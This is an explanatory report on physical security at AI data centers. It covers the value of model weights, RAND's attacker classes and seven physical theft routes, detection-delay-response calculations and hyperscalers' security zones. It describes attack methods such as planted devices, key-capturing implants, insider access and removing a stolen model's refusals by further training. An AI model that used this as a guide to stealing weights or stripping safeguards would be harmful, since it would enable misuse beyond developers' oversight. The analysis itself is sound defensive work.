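# Physical access control and perimeter defense at AI data centers

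## Why physical access to an AI data center matters

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of servers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Physical access control determines who may enter and how far in they may go, using doors, badges, biometric scanners, escorts and searches. Perimeter defense adds fences, sensors, cameras and guards to detect and stop people who try to enter without permission. Ordinary data centers use some of these measures too, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats sites that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place.

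Much of that value lies in the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and expertise, and the weights are the result. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organization RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The study put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

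The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, explains that a developer can monitor what its customers ask of a model but not how a thief uses a private copy, and that a little further training removes the refusals the developer trained into it.

### Where the weights lie, and who goes near them

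The servers stand in rows of cabinets in a data hall. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), reporting on a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia, puts four AI servers with 32 graphics processors in a standard cabinet, and tens of thousands of processors in a single building. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes on storage drives, which a careful operator encrypts. When the model runs, software loads the weights into the working memory of the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. There are usually other copies besides the one in use. RAND warns of backups, files left over from training, and copies that a researcher made for a few days and forgot.

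Many people have to enter a data hall to keep it running. Server technicians replace failed hardware. Racks of accelerators draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, according to Help Net Security, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, so electricians and cooling engineers also work around the machines. Vendors send people to install and repair equipment, cleaners come in, and guards make rounds. Few of these people work with the model itself, but according to RAND, an attacker needs only one service with access to the room or to a device that can reach the sensitive information.

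The traffic may be heaviest in colocation, where an operator rents space to several customers. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a Drudge Retort post quoting from an article, describes constant server changes at these sites, often made by short-term local contractors. The account is second-hand and gives no count.

### What a person in the room can do

A remote attacker has to get into the network, reach the machines that hold the weights, and then transfer terabytes out past any monitoring the operator has. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. Nobody can memorize or dictate them, and a transfer that large is hard to hide.

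Someone standing at the rack can bypass many network defenses. They can attach a device, or carry off a drive or a server without sending any data over the network. They can also reach a management port, which technicians use to administer a server separately from its ordinary traffic. IAPS lists management networks among the channels through which weights could leave. Someone in the room can also see its layout, what is on a screen, or a password being typed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists both removing storage and "shoulder surfing" as physical routes. Shoulder surfing matters more for the paper's subject, the research ideas behind a model, than for weights, because a glance at a screen can reveal an idea but not terabytes of data.

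Physical access matters more as digital defenses improve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, proposes air-gapping the machines that hold the model weights, which means disconnecting them from every outside network. It also proposes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the innermost part of the site. A remote attacker would then have few options except to get a device or a person into the building. According to RAND, the only special requirement for attacking an air-gapped machine is reaching it. Once an infected device or a person has done so, the attack runs much as it would on any other machine.

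Intruders also have different goals, which call for different defenses. Some want to steal a copy of the weights. Others want to implant a device, an altered component, changed software or something similar that gives them access later. Sabotage is a third goal, in which the intruder causes damage that stops or degrades the work. Thiergart and colleagues make the choice of construction rules depend on whether the operator is guarding mainly against theft of weights and encryption keys or against sabotage as well.

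An attacker may be able to sabotage a data center without entering it. Help Net Security reports that on March 1, 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and that regional outages followed. Badge readers cannot prevent such attacks. Outages are also obvious, whereas theft of model weights is harder to notice because copying leaves the original in place, and an implant can go unnoticed until someone looks for it. Access control is therefore mainly concerned with theft and implantation, although the same doors and guards will also stop a saboteur who arrives on foot.

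### Why encryption does not settle the matter

RAND concludes that encryption alone cannot keep an attacker with physical access away from the data. If the operator encrypts its drives, a stolen drive is useless without the key. But legitimate users have to unlock the data to use it. An attacker who gets in once can install a device or program that records the password or key when the next authorized user enters it, or copies the data once that user has opened it. The attacker does not have to break the encryption or be present when this happens.

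RAND gives two examples of commercially available devices, the more expensive of which costs $180, and describes them as working on standard PCs. They are stronger evidence about office computers than about servers in locked cabinets. However, the argument depends only on an authorized user eventually unlocking the data, not on the particular device.

Another gap in AI hardware is that model weights are unencrypted in the accelerators' memory during computation, as Thiergart and colleagues note. Confidential computing is meant to fix this by having the hardware shield that memory from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the commercial accelerators. They also found that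 vendors' threat models, which list the attacks the vendors undertake to resist, exclude physical ones, so the vendors assume that someone else controls physical access to the chips.

### RAND's seven physical routes

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, searched the literature, and arrived at 38 ways of stealing weights. It admitted a route to the list if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. Seven of the 38 involve unauthorized physical access:

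- Direct access: the attacker reaches the machine itself, by breaking in, by a pretext, by posing as someone with a reason to be there, or through a real job in cleaning or maintenance.
- Planted devices: the attacker leaves a storage stick, a cable or some other gadget where an employee is likely to find it and plug it in.
- Devices reached elsewhere: the attacker gets hold of an employee's laptop or phone at home, in a hotel or at a border.
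- Defeat of the entry system: the attacker exploits flaws in the digital locks, cameras or alarms on which the building's security rests.
- Defeat of hardware protection: having reached a tamper-resistant device, the attacker overcomes its protection with laboratory methods, a skill that RAND thinks only large organizations are likely to develop.
- Armed break-in: trained people use violence or drug the guards, at a high risk of arrest and of exposing whoever sent them.
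- Military takeover: soldiers seize the site, as RAND reports they did at data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

A fence does not stop every attack on the list. The laptop in the hotel room is outside any perimeter, and an employee with a valid badge brings in the planted cable.

RAND reports that almost 12% of more than 20,000 data breaches involved some physical element, though its source may define "physical element" differently than RAND does. Organizations in the United States reported these breaches, and government bodies made them public. The breaches were not specific to AI data centers, so the figure shows that physical means are common in data loss generally, but it is little evidence of the odds at a guarded data hall. The experts' estimates did not narrow this down much, because they varied widely on the feasibility of physical access, though they were close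 together on ordinary hacking.

RAND only partly accepts the argument that physical attacks will be fewer because the attacker is more likely to be caught and may face a heavier sentence. Where a site is easy to enter, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals and take almost no risk itself. On that view, attackers are deterred by the difficulty of entry, which the operator controls.

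### Outsiders, insiders and the five attacker classes

An outsider has no right to be in the building and has to defeat the controls at the door or get past them by deception. An insider has legitimate access and misuses it, whether willingly, under pressure or because someone has deceived them. A guard who checks identities properly will stop a stranger dressed as a cleaner, but not a real cleaner who has taken a bribe.

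Nevo's interview includes a calculation of insider risk. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The 98% is an assumption, and access to a room gives a person less power than permission to read the weights. But the risk grows with the number of people, whatever the starting figure. With 500 badge holders at 99.9% each, the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is still about 39%.

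RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
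| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means | Major attack infrastructure without access; or, for the insider, significant access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
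| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations by the top such institutions |

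Each security level is defined by the attackers a system can withstand. RAND lists measures for each level, which add to those of the levels below. Its claims become weaker at the highest levels, going from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", and the experts also agreed less about those levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

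OC3 includes both a disgruntled technician and a criminal gang of ten. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. For a building, the two threats are very different, because the technician already works inside the wall that keeps the gang out. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Each class also includes the capabilities of those below it, so a state operation at OC4 or OC5 may well have an insider on the staff.

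Several successors to the 2024 study appeared in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues published their SL5 draft in March, and the study of algorithmic insights followed in July. Also in July, NIST, the US standards institute, released the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which is voluntary for private companies. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) came out in August. It turns SL3 into 262 controls against 31 routes of attack and estimates that organizations could introduce them within six to twelve months.

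In 2024, RAND held that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that proven technology is now enough for purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models. This claim is based on a design that RAND still recommends prototyping. The sites would also have to operate with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which rules out most commercial uses.

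## How detection, delay and response stop an intruder

Security engineers have a standard method for estimating whether guards will reach an intruder in time. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center for nuclear weapons and security, developed much of it for nuclear sites. The usual textbook is Garcia's *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007). Bennett's *EASI* (1977) describes an early version, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, which ran on a hand-held programmable calculator.

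The method treats fences, sensors and guards as one system with three functions. Detection means noticing the intruder, delay means slowing them down, and response means getting enough guards to the right place to stop them.

The calculation does not include deterrence. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) leave it out of the *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, a Sandia report, because it is nearly impossible to measure. They add that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that its defenses deterred anyone. Garcia also gives deterrence little value in an interview, *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013). RAND may be right that attackers avoid sites that are hard to enter, but that does not give designers a number they can use.

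### The terms

An adversary path is the ordered series of actions an intruder takes to reach a target and steal or sabotage it. For example, an intruder might climb a fence, force two doors and open a rack. At each step the intruder may use force, stealth or deceit. A typical site has hundreds of possible paths, according to *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez and Snell, 2007), training material from a Sandia course.

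An intruder is detected only if a sensor reacts, the signal reaches the alarm station, and a person there judges that the alarm is real. Rodriguez and Snell multiply the probabilities of these three steps to get the probability of detection. If a door sensor reacts to 95% of forced entries, 99% of its signals get through and the operator recognizes 85% of real alarms, the probability of detection is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.80.

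Delay is the time an intruder needs to get past a barrier or cross an area. Response time runs from the alarm to the arrival of enough guards to stop the intruder. It includes checking the alarm, relaying it, collecting equipment, traveling and taking up positions. Rodriguez and Snell advise planners to use a response time that the guards can reliably meet, which will normally be longer than their average.

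The critical detection point is the last place on the intruder's path where an alarm still gives the guards enough time to stop the attack. Shull's *Selection Optimization of Testing Analysis* (2021) gives an example path that takes the intruder 388 seconds, while the guards need 300 seconds to respond, so the intruder must be detected within the first 88 seconds. If sensors further along the path are the first to detect the intruder, the guards will arrive too late.

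### The two formulas

The first formula gives the probability of interruption, P_I, which is the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder in time:

P_I = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that sensor i detects the intruder, so 1 − p_i is the chance that it misses. Multiplying these chances together (Π) gives the chance that every sensor misses. The product includes only the sensors that the intruder passes while the remaining delay is longer than the response time.

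Arriving in time is not the same as winning. The second formula therefore multiplies P_I by the probability of neutralization, P_N, the chance that the guards stop the intruder once they have arrived:

P_E = P_I × P_N

P_E is the effectiveness of the whole system along that path. Whitehead and colleagues count a win for the guards if the attackers are dead, are captured or give up and flee.

### A worked example

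In a hypothetical data center, the guards need 300 seconds to respond. An outsider has to pass a fence, the building door and the data hall door, then break into a locked cage and do the work at the rack. Each sensor triggers an alarm when the outsider starts to breach its barrier.

| Barrier | Delay | Time left at the alarm | In time? | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 30 s | 420 s | Yes | 0.5 |
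| Building door | 120 s | 390 s | Yes | 0.8 |
| Hall door | 90 s | 270 s | No | Does not count |
| Cage and rack | 180 s | 180 s | No | Does not count |

An alarm at the hall door leaves the guards 270 seconds, 30 fewer than they need, so only an alarm at the fence or the building door gives them enough time. The chance that both miss the intruder is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability of interruption, P_I, is 0.90. If the guards defeat the intruder in seven out of ten interruptions, the probability that the whole system works, P_E, is 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63, and more than a third of such attacks would succeed.

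The delays are invented but plausible. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design guide, gives sample times of 8 to 10 seconds to climb a fence, one to two minutes to breach a building door, two to four minutes to breach a hardened interior door, and three minutes to do the work in the room.

The result depends heavily on when each alarm sounds. If the building-door sensor reacts only once the door is open, the intruder has already used up the door's 120 seconds of delay. With 270 seconds left, the alarm comes too late. Only detection at the fence is still early enough, so P_I drops to 0.5 and P_E to 0.35, although the doors, sensors and guards are the same as before. Rodriguez and Snell therefore have the analyst enter whether detection comes at the beginning, middle or end of each delay.

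### Why delay without detection buys nothing

Suppose the operator replaces the fence with a wall that takes ten minutes to climb, but doesn't install a better sensor. The intruder's total time rises from 7 minutes to 16 and a half. But if nobody detects the intruder until the hall door, 270 seconds still remain and the guards still arrive late, because the extra delay came before they set out. Whitehead and colleagues give delay before detection no value, except that it may deter some attackers. Training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, *PPS Design* (2025), still list "delay after detection" as a design principle.

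Detection without delay is just as useless. If an intruder can open a rack in a minute, even an excellent sensor on it won't give the guards enough time to respond. Designers therefore try to put sensors far from the target and strong barriers close to it.

The strength also has to be roughly even all the way round. Whitehead and colleagues describe a hollow fire door set in two feet of reinforced concrete, which wastes the wall's strength, and a costly vault door in a wall that someone with hand tools could get through in seconds. They add that complete balance is neither possible nor desirable, because some walls are thick for structural reasons and a door can be weaker than the wall and still be good enough.

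For the same reason, analysts rate a site by its critical path, the one with the lowest P_I. Suppose the invented building also has a loading door that takes 45 seconds to force and has a sensor with a detection probability of 0.3. An alarm there leaves 315 seconds, which is just enough time to respond. P_I on this path is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, and the whole site gets that rating however good the main entrance is. To find the critical path, analysts draw an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the site as a series of areas with every door, wall, duct and gate between them. Sometimes two areas that should be several layers apart share a wall, so the diagram needs a line that skips the layers between them.

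### An insider with a valid badge

An insider with a badge that opens the gate, the building and the hall passes these barriers with almost no delay, and the sensors detect nothing unusual. The probability of detection is zero at both the fence and the building door, so the probability of interruption is P_I = 1 − (1 × 1) = 0. The probability that the system stops the insider, P_E, is then also zero, however good the guards are.

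A perfect sensor on the cage would not change this, because only 180 seconds remain when the insider starts to break in and the guards need 300 to arrive. The operator would have to make the cage much stronger or bring the guards closer. If a guard can arrive in 120 seconds and the cage sensor works nine times out of ten, P_I rises to 0.90.

Even a sensor on the cage fails against a technician whose job includes opening it, because the sensor registers an ordinary visit. Detection then depends on someone recognizing that the technician is doing something wrong. Whitehead and colleagues count a two-person rule as a form of detection, as long as the second person has a reliable way to raise the alarm.

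The formulas still apply to an insider, but the path has to begin at the first unauthorized act, which may come late. Whitehead and colleagues note that an insider can start at any point along the path. Sandia's early modelers treated insiders separately from forcible entry, with a model for each. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried out both models, along with two others from Sandia, on an example fuel plant and an example reactor.

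### Stopping a thief at the exit, and why that fails for an implant

A thief has to get out with the stolen object, which gives the guards more time. Suppose the intruder in the worked example pulls out a drive and needs another 60 seconds to leave the site. An alarm at the hall door now gives the guards 330 seconds, which is enough to intercept the intruder. If that door's sensor has a detection probability of 0.9, P_I rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

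Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) includes a training exercise in which a thief stealing nuclear fuel needs 140 seconds to leave. The guards need 146 seconds to respond. With the exit included, 261 seconds remain once the thief is through the vault wall, well over what the guards need. Without it, only 121 seconds would remain, so detection at the vault wall, where it is most likely, would come too late for the guards to stop the theft.

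Rodriguez and Snell describe a stricter goal: interrupting the thief before the thief moves the object. The analyst then ignores the exit. This is more cautious and also less work, because if a thief can enter and leave by any route, the number of possible round trips is the square of the number of routes. At a site with 20 routes, the analyst studies 20 ways in instead of 400 round trips.

An intruder who plants a device finishes the job at the rack and takes nothing out of the building, so an exit search finds nothing. Guards who catch the intruder on the way out can still search the rack and remove the device if they know which rack the person visited, but if nobody noticed the visit, they have no reason to look. Protecting against a secret implant therefore requires denial of access, which means guards must arrive before the intruder can work on the machine. A thief who sends weights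 out over a network connection also finishes at the rack, but one who copies them to a drive still has to carry the drive out.

Detecting an attack after it has happened still has some value, but how much depends on the attack. Sicherhan's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* models the chance that periodic checks such as inventories reveal an insider's theft of nuclear material, including cases where the insider covers it up. A similar inventory in a data hall would reveal a missing drive but not a copied one. Regular hardware inspections might find an implant, and finding it sooner would limit how much data it could collect.

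### When one failure defeats several layers

Multiplying the chances of a miss is valid only if the sensors are independent, as Rodriguez and Snell state. A miss at the fence must not make a miss at the door more likely. Real sensors often share a power supply, a computer or a person, so one fault can disable several at once. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

If ten sensors in a row each have a 0.8 probability of detecting an intruder, multiplying their miss probabilities puts the chance that all ten miss at 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten send their alarms through one server that is down 1% of the time, an intruder who arrives during an outage passes them all undetected. The true chance of a complete miss is then about one in a hundred, and adding sensors on the same server will not reduce it.

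In the two-sensor example above, a random outage of this kind lowers P_I only from 0.90 to 0.89. An attacker who causes the outage or waits for it is a greater danger, because P_I is then zero.

A shared database creates the same weakness even without an outage. If every door checks badges against one list, a single false record can open them all, and each door logs a normal visit. Relying on one operator to assess every alarm creates a similar problem, because an operator who is asleep, bribed or worn down by nuisance alarms affects both the fence and the doors.

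The solution is to make the layers depend on different things. Whitehead and colleagues call for backup power, redundant equipment that takes over automatically, and an alarm network in which staff can quickly find any single point of failure. They also allow for sending guards when a component fails, before anyone knows why, since the cause may be sabotage. For badge records, the innermost door could check its own list, maintained by different staff.

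Computers make these dependencies harder to see. An attack on the computer network that a physical security system runs on can change the chances of detection, interruption and neutralization, so Gordon and Wyss (2005), at Sandia, compared two methods for analyzing such systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), includes sample test plans for backup power and tamper alarms and considers some combined physical and cyber attacks, but leaves the assessment of computer security to other documents. An operator who also assesses physical and computer security separately needs someone to check how they affect each other.

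### Criticism of the model, and the replies

The arithmetic is exact, but many of its inputs are estimates. Rodriguez and Snell acknowledge that there is seldom enough data to know how widely delay times vary. They also say that their simplified version of EASI analyzes only one path, uses estimates throughout, leaves out the fight between guards and intruders, and "does not readily show lack of vulnerability." A high score on one path may only mean that the analyst has not found a more vulnerable one.

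Better testing answers part of this objection, though demonstrating a high detection rate takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor detects at least 90% of intrusions, a tester needs 29 trials in a row without a miss. Shull proposes testing first at the critical detection point, which is also the point that test results are most likely to move.

Another weakness is that the simple formula counts an alarm in full if it leaves one second to spare and not at all if it is one second late. The full EASI method avoids this by giving each time in the calculation an average and a standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. In *EASI Model*, an appendix to her textbook, Garcia multiplies the probability of detection by the probability that the message reaches the guards, then by the chance that they arrive before the intruder finishes.

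The difference is large when the margin is small. The 2011 Sandia exercise also includes a sabotage path on which the main timely alarm leaves the guards 164 seconds to respond, and they take 146 on average, give or take 44. The simple rule would put P_I at about 0.78, allowing for a 3% chance that an alarm message fails. EASI gives 0.54 because the guards are often slow enough, or the intruder quick enough, to eliminate the 18-second margin.

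The standard deviations in that exercise are around 30% of the average times. If the times in the worked example have the same spread and are independent and normally distributed, P_I falls from 0.90 to about 0.74 and P_E from 0.63 to 0.52. Narrowly passing the simple test is therefore not enough to show that a site is safe.

Some critics argue instead that the method overestimates intruders. *Development of a statistically based access delay timeline methodology*, a 2013 Sandia paper, objects that analysts add up the times for each task without accounting for how stress and a long series of tasks slow people down. Analysts also tend to use worst-case times for a highly skilled attacker, which the paper says is often unrealistic. The calculated delay is then too short, and the operator pays for barriers and guards that it may not need. The argument for worst-case times is that it is better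 to overspend than to let an intruder through. This argument is strong for model weights, because a single theft is irreversible, but it does not establish how much extra cost is reasonable.

The model is more reliable for comparing improvements. In the sabotage exercise, cutting the response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises P_I from 0.54 to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the target brings it to 0.99. Then adding a sensor on the inner fence leaves it at 0.99, so the sensor would be a waste of money. At another example site, from Rodriguez and Snell, a fence sensor is the best purchase. That site has only one sensor that can give a timely alarm, and adding one at the fence raises P_I from 0.60 to 0.96. If the guards take seven minutes to respond, it raises P_I from zero to 0.90. These comparisons also rest on estimates, but an analyst can vary them to see whether the ranking holds.

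P_N is the least certain input. Whitehead and colleagues report that there is no accepted standard method for calculating it. Expert opinions differ with no way to settle which is right, and mock battles are expensive, rare and sometimes misleading. The value also depends on how a win is defined. In their simplest example, one guard and one attacker each have a 50% chance of hitting with every shot, but P_N is 67% rather than 50% because the case where both die counts as a win. Rodriguez and Snell suggest that a site can size, equip and train its force until P_N is close to one. That may be possible for a nuclear plant with an armed protective force, but a data center whose guards only observe and report can't be rated on that assumption.

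Finally, attackers adapt, and the method only partly accounts for this. It assumes that the intruder finds the weakest path, avoids detection before the critical detection point and hurries after it, but it covers only the paths and tactics the analyst thought of. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) discusses a related problem in electricity grids, where earlier work had proposed finding the most damaging attacks and protecting against them. The paper cites a study in which hardening even a significant share of a grid did not greatly reduce the damage from an intelligent attack. This result does not carry over directly to a data hall, which has far fewer alternative targets than a grid. But an attacker who finds the hall too well guarded can still look for another copy of the weights or recruit someone who already has a badge.

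## Security zones at hyperscale data centers and AI developers' sites

Operators divide a data center into security zones. Each zone has one set of entry rules and a barrier that people can cross only at controlled points, such as a gate or a guarded door. Most of the delays and sensors along the possible paths to a rack are at the zone boundaries.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are hyperscalers, meaning they run their own very large data centers. All three publish descriptions of their security zones, largely to reassure customers and auditors. These descriptions are good evidence of which kinds of control the companies use, but not of how well the controls work, because none gives a detection rate or a response time.

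### Google's six layers

Google's *Protecting the world’s data with industry-leading security* lists six layers, starting at the edge of the property:

1. Property boundary: signs and a fence surround the site.
2. Secure perimeter: an anti-climb fence and a vehicle crash barrier protect the exterior. Thermal cameras with overlapping views watch it, and guards patrol it day and night.
3. Building access: everyone who enters needs authorization and has to pass several checkpoints, with an ID badge and an iris scan.
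4. Security operations center: security staff monitor the site from here all year round.
5. Data center floor: few people may enter the data hall, and they must prove their identity in more than one way.
6. Crusher room: authorized staff destroy old storage devices here so that nobody can recover the data.

An intruder on the way to a rack crosses at most four of these six layers, because the operations center and the crusher room are separate rooms, not rings around the servers. The operations center still matters on every path, because its staff assess the alarms.

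In *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, Google employee Wong (2020) describes two rules that apply throughout the site. The first is least privilege, meaning people get only the access their jobs require. Every access point has a badge reader, and clearance for Layer 2 does not give access to Layer 3. The second rule is one badge swipe per entry. Each gate or door must close before the next person or vehicle can badge in, and the system alerts security staff if a door stays open too long. At some layers, people also pass through a "circle lock", a tubular form of mantrap.

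The loading dock is a special section of Layer 3. According to Wong, trucks need approval to reach it, a guard has to be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves, and the dock room is physically isolated from the rest of the data center. The isolation prevents a delivery driver from wandering into the building. These measures are less effective against an implant hidden in a server before shipping, because the delivery looks normal to the guard.

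The crusher room is for copies of data that are no longer in use. Wong reports that Google tags each hard drive and scans the tag throughout the drive's life. When a drive fails a performance test, staff take it out of the inventory and overwrite it with zeros. If they can't erase it, they lock it away until they can destroy it. In a June 2024 security overview, Google adds that a retired drive must pass two independent checks before it leaves the company's custody, and that staff shred on site any drive that fails.

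According to the same overview, Google encrypts traffic between its cloud workloads but exempts some high-performance workloads, provided their traffic stays inside the physical security layers at the edge of the data center. That traffic therefore depends partly on physical security for the protection that encryption provides elsewhere.

### From arm's length to the running machine

All six layers can fail to stop an insider whose badge opens the data hall. Google addresses this case in a paper last updated in May 2024, where some threat scenarios assume that the attacker already has legitimate access to the floor. The paper covers the "physical-to-logical space", which extends from an arm's length in front of a machine to the software running on it. Google uses three controls in this space.

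Hardware hardening reduces the number of ways to connect to a machine. Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones in firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. It encrypts stored data and monitors storage devices for tampering. Where the hardware supports it, a new device must prove its identity before joining the running system. "In certain scenarios," Google also encloses the rack in a secure cabinet that can set off an alarm.

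The second control is detecting unusual events. Small management computers inside the servers report login attempts, newly inserted devices and signals from tamper sensors. Some machines also have a hardware root of trust, a component used to prove that the monitoring software started up unaltered. This makes it harder for an attacker who has replaced the software to send false reports that nothing is wrong.

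Google calls the third control system self-defense. Software combines the reports and picks out a few high-risk events. The paper's example is an alarm from a rack door together with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case. The affected workloads can then shut down sensitive services and wipe sensitive data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines.

In the worked example of the invented data center, an alarm at the cage came too late for the guards to stop a theft. If the network cuts off the rack within a few seconds, the same alarm comes early enough to protect the data, though guards still have to come and deal with the person.

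Google concludes that even an attacker who gets physical access to a machine "can't extract any data", but the paper reports no tests to support this. The claim also depends on the sensors reacting and the software recognizing the event as an attack. A technician with a genuine repair order also opens the rack door and the case, so the software has to distinguish expected repairs from attacks. An insider may still be able to attack the machine during a scheduled repair.

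Automatic wiping protects against theft, but it is less useful against a saboteur, who wants to interrupt the work. A false alarm can also interrupt it. The paper describes Google's servers in general and does not mention AI accelerators or specify which racks get the secure enclosures.

### How Amazon, Microsoft and Meta differ

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its sites into layers. The *Perimeter Layer* covers the grounds and gates, the *Infrastructure Layer* covers the building and its power, cooling and fire equipment, and the *Data Layer* covers the server rooms, the only area that holds customer data. Microsoft describes its security in the order a person encounters it, from the fence to the rack and back out.

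| Place | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Anti-climb fence, crash barrier, thermal cameras, patrols | Depends on the location; may include fences, guards and intrusion sensors | Steel and concrete fence, lighting, cameras, patrols, bollards |
| Building entrance | Badge and iris scan | Security staff, two-factor and biometric checks | Security staff, then two-factor check with biometrics |
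| Data hall entrance | More than one authentication factor | More than one authentication factor | Prior approval and full-body metal screening |
| Rack | Hardened machines, some in secure enclosures | Servers that warn staff of attempts to remove data | Locked racks, cameras on front and back |
| Way out | Not described | Badge needed to leave the server room | Second metal screening and a final checkpoint |

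An empty or vague entry does not mean the control is missing. Google's 2024 overview, for example, mentions metal detectors and laser-based intrusion sensors but not where they are located.

The most useful feature of Amazon's scheme is the separate layer for plant equipment, which lets an electrician service the backup generators without permission to enter the server rooms. Amazon does not grant access to any layer by default. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, each request must name the layer and a business reason, and the permission expires after a set time even if the person still works for Amazon. Keeping plant work separate from the server rooms is harder at AI sites, because cooling engineers have to work at the racks.

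Amazon also requires people to badge out of a server room. An alarm sounds if someone leaves without doing so or enters without authenticating. Unlike a check only at entry, two-way badging can reveal that someone is still inside, or that a person leaving never properly came in, provided that staff act on the alarm.

Fortune (2015) described three perimeters at Amazon's data centers, the outermost a fence that was either crash-rated against vehicles or backed by concrete barriers. Amazon now says only that the features of its outer perimeter vary by location. Microsoft says that tall fences enclose every inch of its perimeter.

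Microsoft puts more emphasis on what people carry, screening everyone for metal on entering and leaving the data hall and allowing only approved devices inside. The screening can catch someone bringing in a device to plant or taking out a stolen drive. The cameras on every rack could later show investigators who stood where. Microsoft keeps its recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise, so the footage may be gone if an implant is discovered after that.

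Amazon and Google both make claims about their innermost defenses that outsiders cannot check. Amazon says its servers can warn employees of attempts to remove data and that a breached server shuts itself off, but it does not explain how. Google does describe which signals its systems combine.

Meta (2026) gives much less detail. An article explaining data centers to the public says that physical security "might include surveillance cameras, fire suppression systems, and access controls". This would be true of almost any office building, and the article does not describe how Meta divides its 32 data centers into zones. Meta's job advertisement for an *IDC Security Engineer* shows that the company has a data center security team and wants its engineers to know about physical security, but it does not describe what the team has built.

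### Cages, locks and shared buildings

A hyperscaler that owns its site can set the access rules from the fence to the rack. In a colocation facility, the landlord controls the fence, entrance, corridors and loading dock, and usually supplies the guards. The customer's servers often stand inside a cage, a metal mesh enclosure with its own locked door. Smaller customers may rent only a locked cabinet.

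The other customers' technicians are therefore allowed through the gate and up to the cage, so a strong fence around the shared building does not help against them. They are outsiders to the AI company, but they look like insiders in the path calculation because the outer sensors register a normal visit. In the hypothetical data center, such a technician would set off the first alarm only at the cage, when the guards can no longer arrive in time.

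The cage must then provide most of the protection. It has to be closed on all sides, including above a false ceiling and below a raised floor, or people can get around the locked door. Mesh lets people see in, so a customer that wants to keep its equipment out of sight needs solid panels or a room of its own. The cage also needs sensors that alert someone who can respond quickly. A company that rents an entire hall or building avoids most of these problems, though the landlord's staff may still have keys.

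Rack locks add another barrier inside the cage, but their protection depends on control of the keys. Microsoft says it stores its keys in an electronic system that opens only with a security officer's badge and PIN, and issues a key only to a person whose badge carries the right access level. Keys may not leave the site, and staff audit them daily. If a key goes missing, Microsoft may have to change anything from the lock on a single rack to every lock in the facility. A lost electronic badge doesn't require this, because staff can cancel it immediately.

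At a shared loading dock, the landlord's staff or another customer's contractors may be able to reach new servers before they get to the tenant's cage. Google can post a guard at its own dock, but a tenant has to send someone to meet each delivery or seal the crates so that tampering shows.

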